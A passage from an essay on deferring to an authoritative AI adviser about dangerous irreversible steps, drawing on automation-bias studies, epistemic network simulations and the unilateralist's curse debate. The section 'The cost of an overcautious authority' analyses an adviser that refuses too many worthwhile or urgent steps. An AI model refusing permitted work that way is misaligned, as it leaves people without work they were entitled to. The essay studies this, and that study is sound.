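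Copying at that rate is plausible. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a Cambridge student's prize essay, cites a study of 1,372 people in which about 80% followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Correct advice raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, but their confidence rose in both cases.

Hatmi also simulated an organisation of 200 employees who increasingly relied on AI. Their average errors fell by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. Part of this result comes from the set-up, which makes the AI least reliable in the quarters when outside shocks hit. But advice on irreversible steps might well follow the same pattern, since an unprecedented danger is unlike anything in the adviser's training and is also where an error would do the most harm.

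In the simulation, employees lost skill as they relied on the AI, so fewer could have corrected it later. Using AI from several vendors cut the worst losses by about 15%. Those losses fell further when employees had to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, although this worked less well for employees whose judgment was poor. A laboratory director could likewise record an estimate of a step's danger before seeing the adviser's verdict. The director would still have to obey a refusal, but a growing gap between directors' estimates and the adviser's verdicts would give the adviser's operator a reason to look for a fault.

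### Whether less communication protects minority views

Relying on a common source can also keep people from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Zollman (2007) illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four imaginary medical researchers. They put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each tests whichever treatment they think is better. The new one is better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly unfavourable results. When all four share these results, even the most hopeful puts the chance at only 46%, so nobody tries the new treatment again or finds out that it is better. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have favoured the new treatment and run another experiment.

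Zollman then simulated larger groups of up to about ten researchers. In some, the researchers formed a circle and each heard only from two neighbours. In others, everyone also heard from one central researcher. In the rest, everyone heard from everyone. The circle was the most likely to settle on the better treatment, but also the slowest. Full communication was the fastest and least reliable, and the group with a central researcher fell in between. Two economists, Bala and Goyal, had earlier called such widely heard researchers a "royal family" and showed that adding one could mislead even an infinitely large community.

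An authoritative adviser resembles the royal family, but in Zollman's simulations the total amount of communication mattered more than how unequally it was spread. So five advisers that all read one another's results might do worse than one that everyone consults.

The models also concern a good option that people abandon too soon, so they do not directly apply to a harmful, irreversible step, which nobody can try twice. They fit research into the danger more closely. If a trusted adviser declares a risk negligible, funders may stop paying people to study it, and evidence that the adviser was wrong may never appear.

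A later paper, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017), reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that his effect is fragile. Zollman had assumed success rates of 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, raising the new treatment's rate to 51% shrank the circle's advantage to less than 2 percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. Larger groups also gained little from the circle. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.1% of the time, in about 20 rounds, while the circle always reached it but took nearly 2,000 rounds.

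The advantage survived where learning was hard because there were few researchers, little data per round and two nearly equal options. Judging an unprecedented danger probably involves at least the first two conditions, so the effect might still matter there. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community short of good data has better remedies than hiding some of it. It can keep a few stubborn or exploratory researchers working on the unpopular option, or demand more evidence before anyone accepts a conclusion. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents only try to sway the others, and better-connected groups did better in that model. Isolation could therefore make a captured adviser harder to expose.

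Keeping different views alive for a while helped in all these models. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever preserves disagreement can also delay agreement on the right answer. With an authoritative adviser, the way to keep a minority view alive with the least delay is probably to fund a team that studies rejected possibilities whatever the current verdict, and to let everyone see its results.

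### The cost of an overcautious authority

An adviser can also be wrong by refusing too much. If it underrates every step by 1, it refuses half of all steps worth +1. Out of ten such steps, the actors would miss five on average, compared with 1.6 under an unbiased adviser. Asking again helps only if the adviser's errors change. An unbiased adviser that makes a new, independent error each time refuses the same +1 step twice in a row only 2.5% of the time, but one that relies on the same mistaken theory will refuse it again.

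Some wrongly refused steps are urgent. If a step would prevent a different disaster, such as by defending against an engineered disease, refusing it may be as irreversible as approving it. An adviser that considers only the danger of acting would systematically get these cases wrong.

Dissenters have often been right against a settled consensus. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* recounts how Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were right that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But the case is weaker evidence about the influence of a single source than it once seemed, because searches of the earlier medical literature suggest that most researchers had dropped the bacterial explanation before the study often blamed for ending work on it.

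*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses such cases to object to a general rule of deference. Its examples of beneficial lone action include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The post argues that plenty of forces already hold people back, including the wish to conform, loyalty to one's group, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that a rule of deference would add another. It accepts that weapons technology needs special caution, but argues that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

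Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may support acting alone. They suggest that the curse once offset excessive deference, and they give two other explanations. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more dramatic. Or humanity may have been lucky. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if each success were a separate bet, but they may all have depended on whether science and innovation would turn out to be good for people. In that case, the successes were closer to one large bet that humanity won.

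These explanations lead to different advice. Actors should defer more now if past outcomes were luck, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, they should defer more only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, which now rewards originality with prizes and honours. According to the forum post, the old pressures are permanent.

History is a poor guide to steps that could end everything, because nobody would have survived to record a lone act that did. Hand-washing was different, because doctors could have stopped if it had not worked. The post's hardest example for defenders of an authoritative adviser is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that the automated system he was supposed to rely on had given a false warning of American missiles. But he used his own judgment to hold back, which an authoritative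 adviser need not prevent.

The rules could treat the adviser's approval as permission rather than an instruction, so that a laboratory acts only if its own director also judges the step worthwhile. In the five-actor model, with directors who judge independently, this lowers the chance that a single harmful step goes ahead from 16% to 9% under an unbiased adviser, and from 50% to 29% under one biased by +1. Almost no additional good steps are missed, because at least one of the five directors nearly always recognises a step worth +1. If the directors merely repeat the adviser's verdict, the chances of a harmful step return to 16% and 50%.
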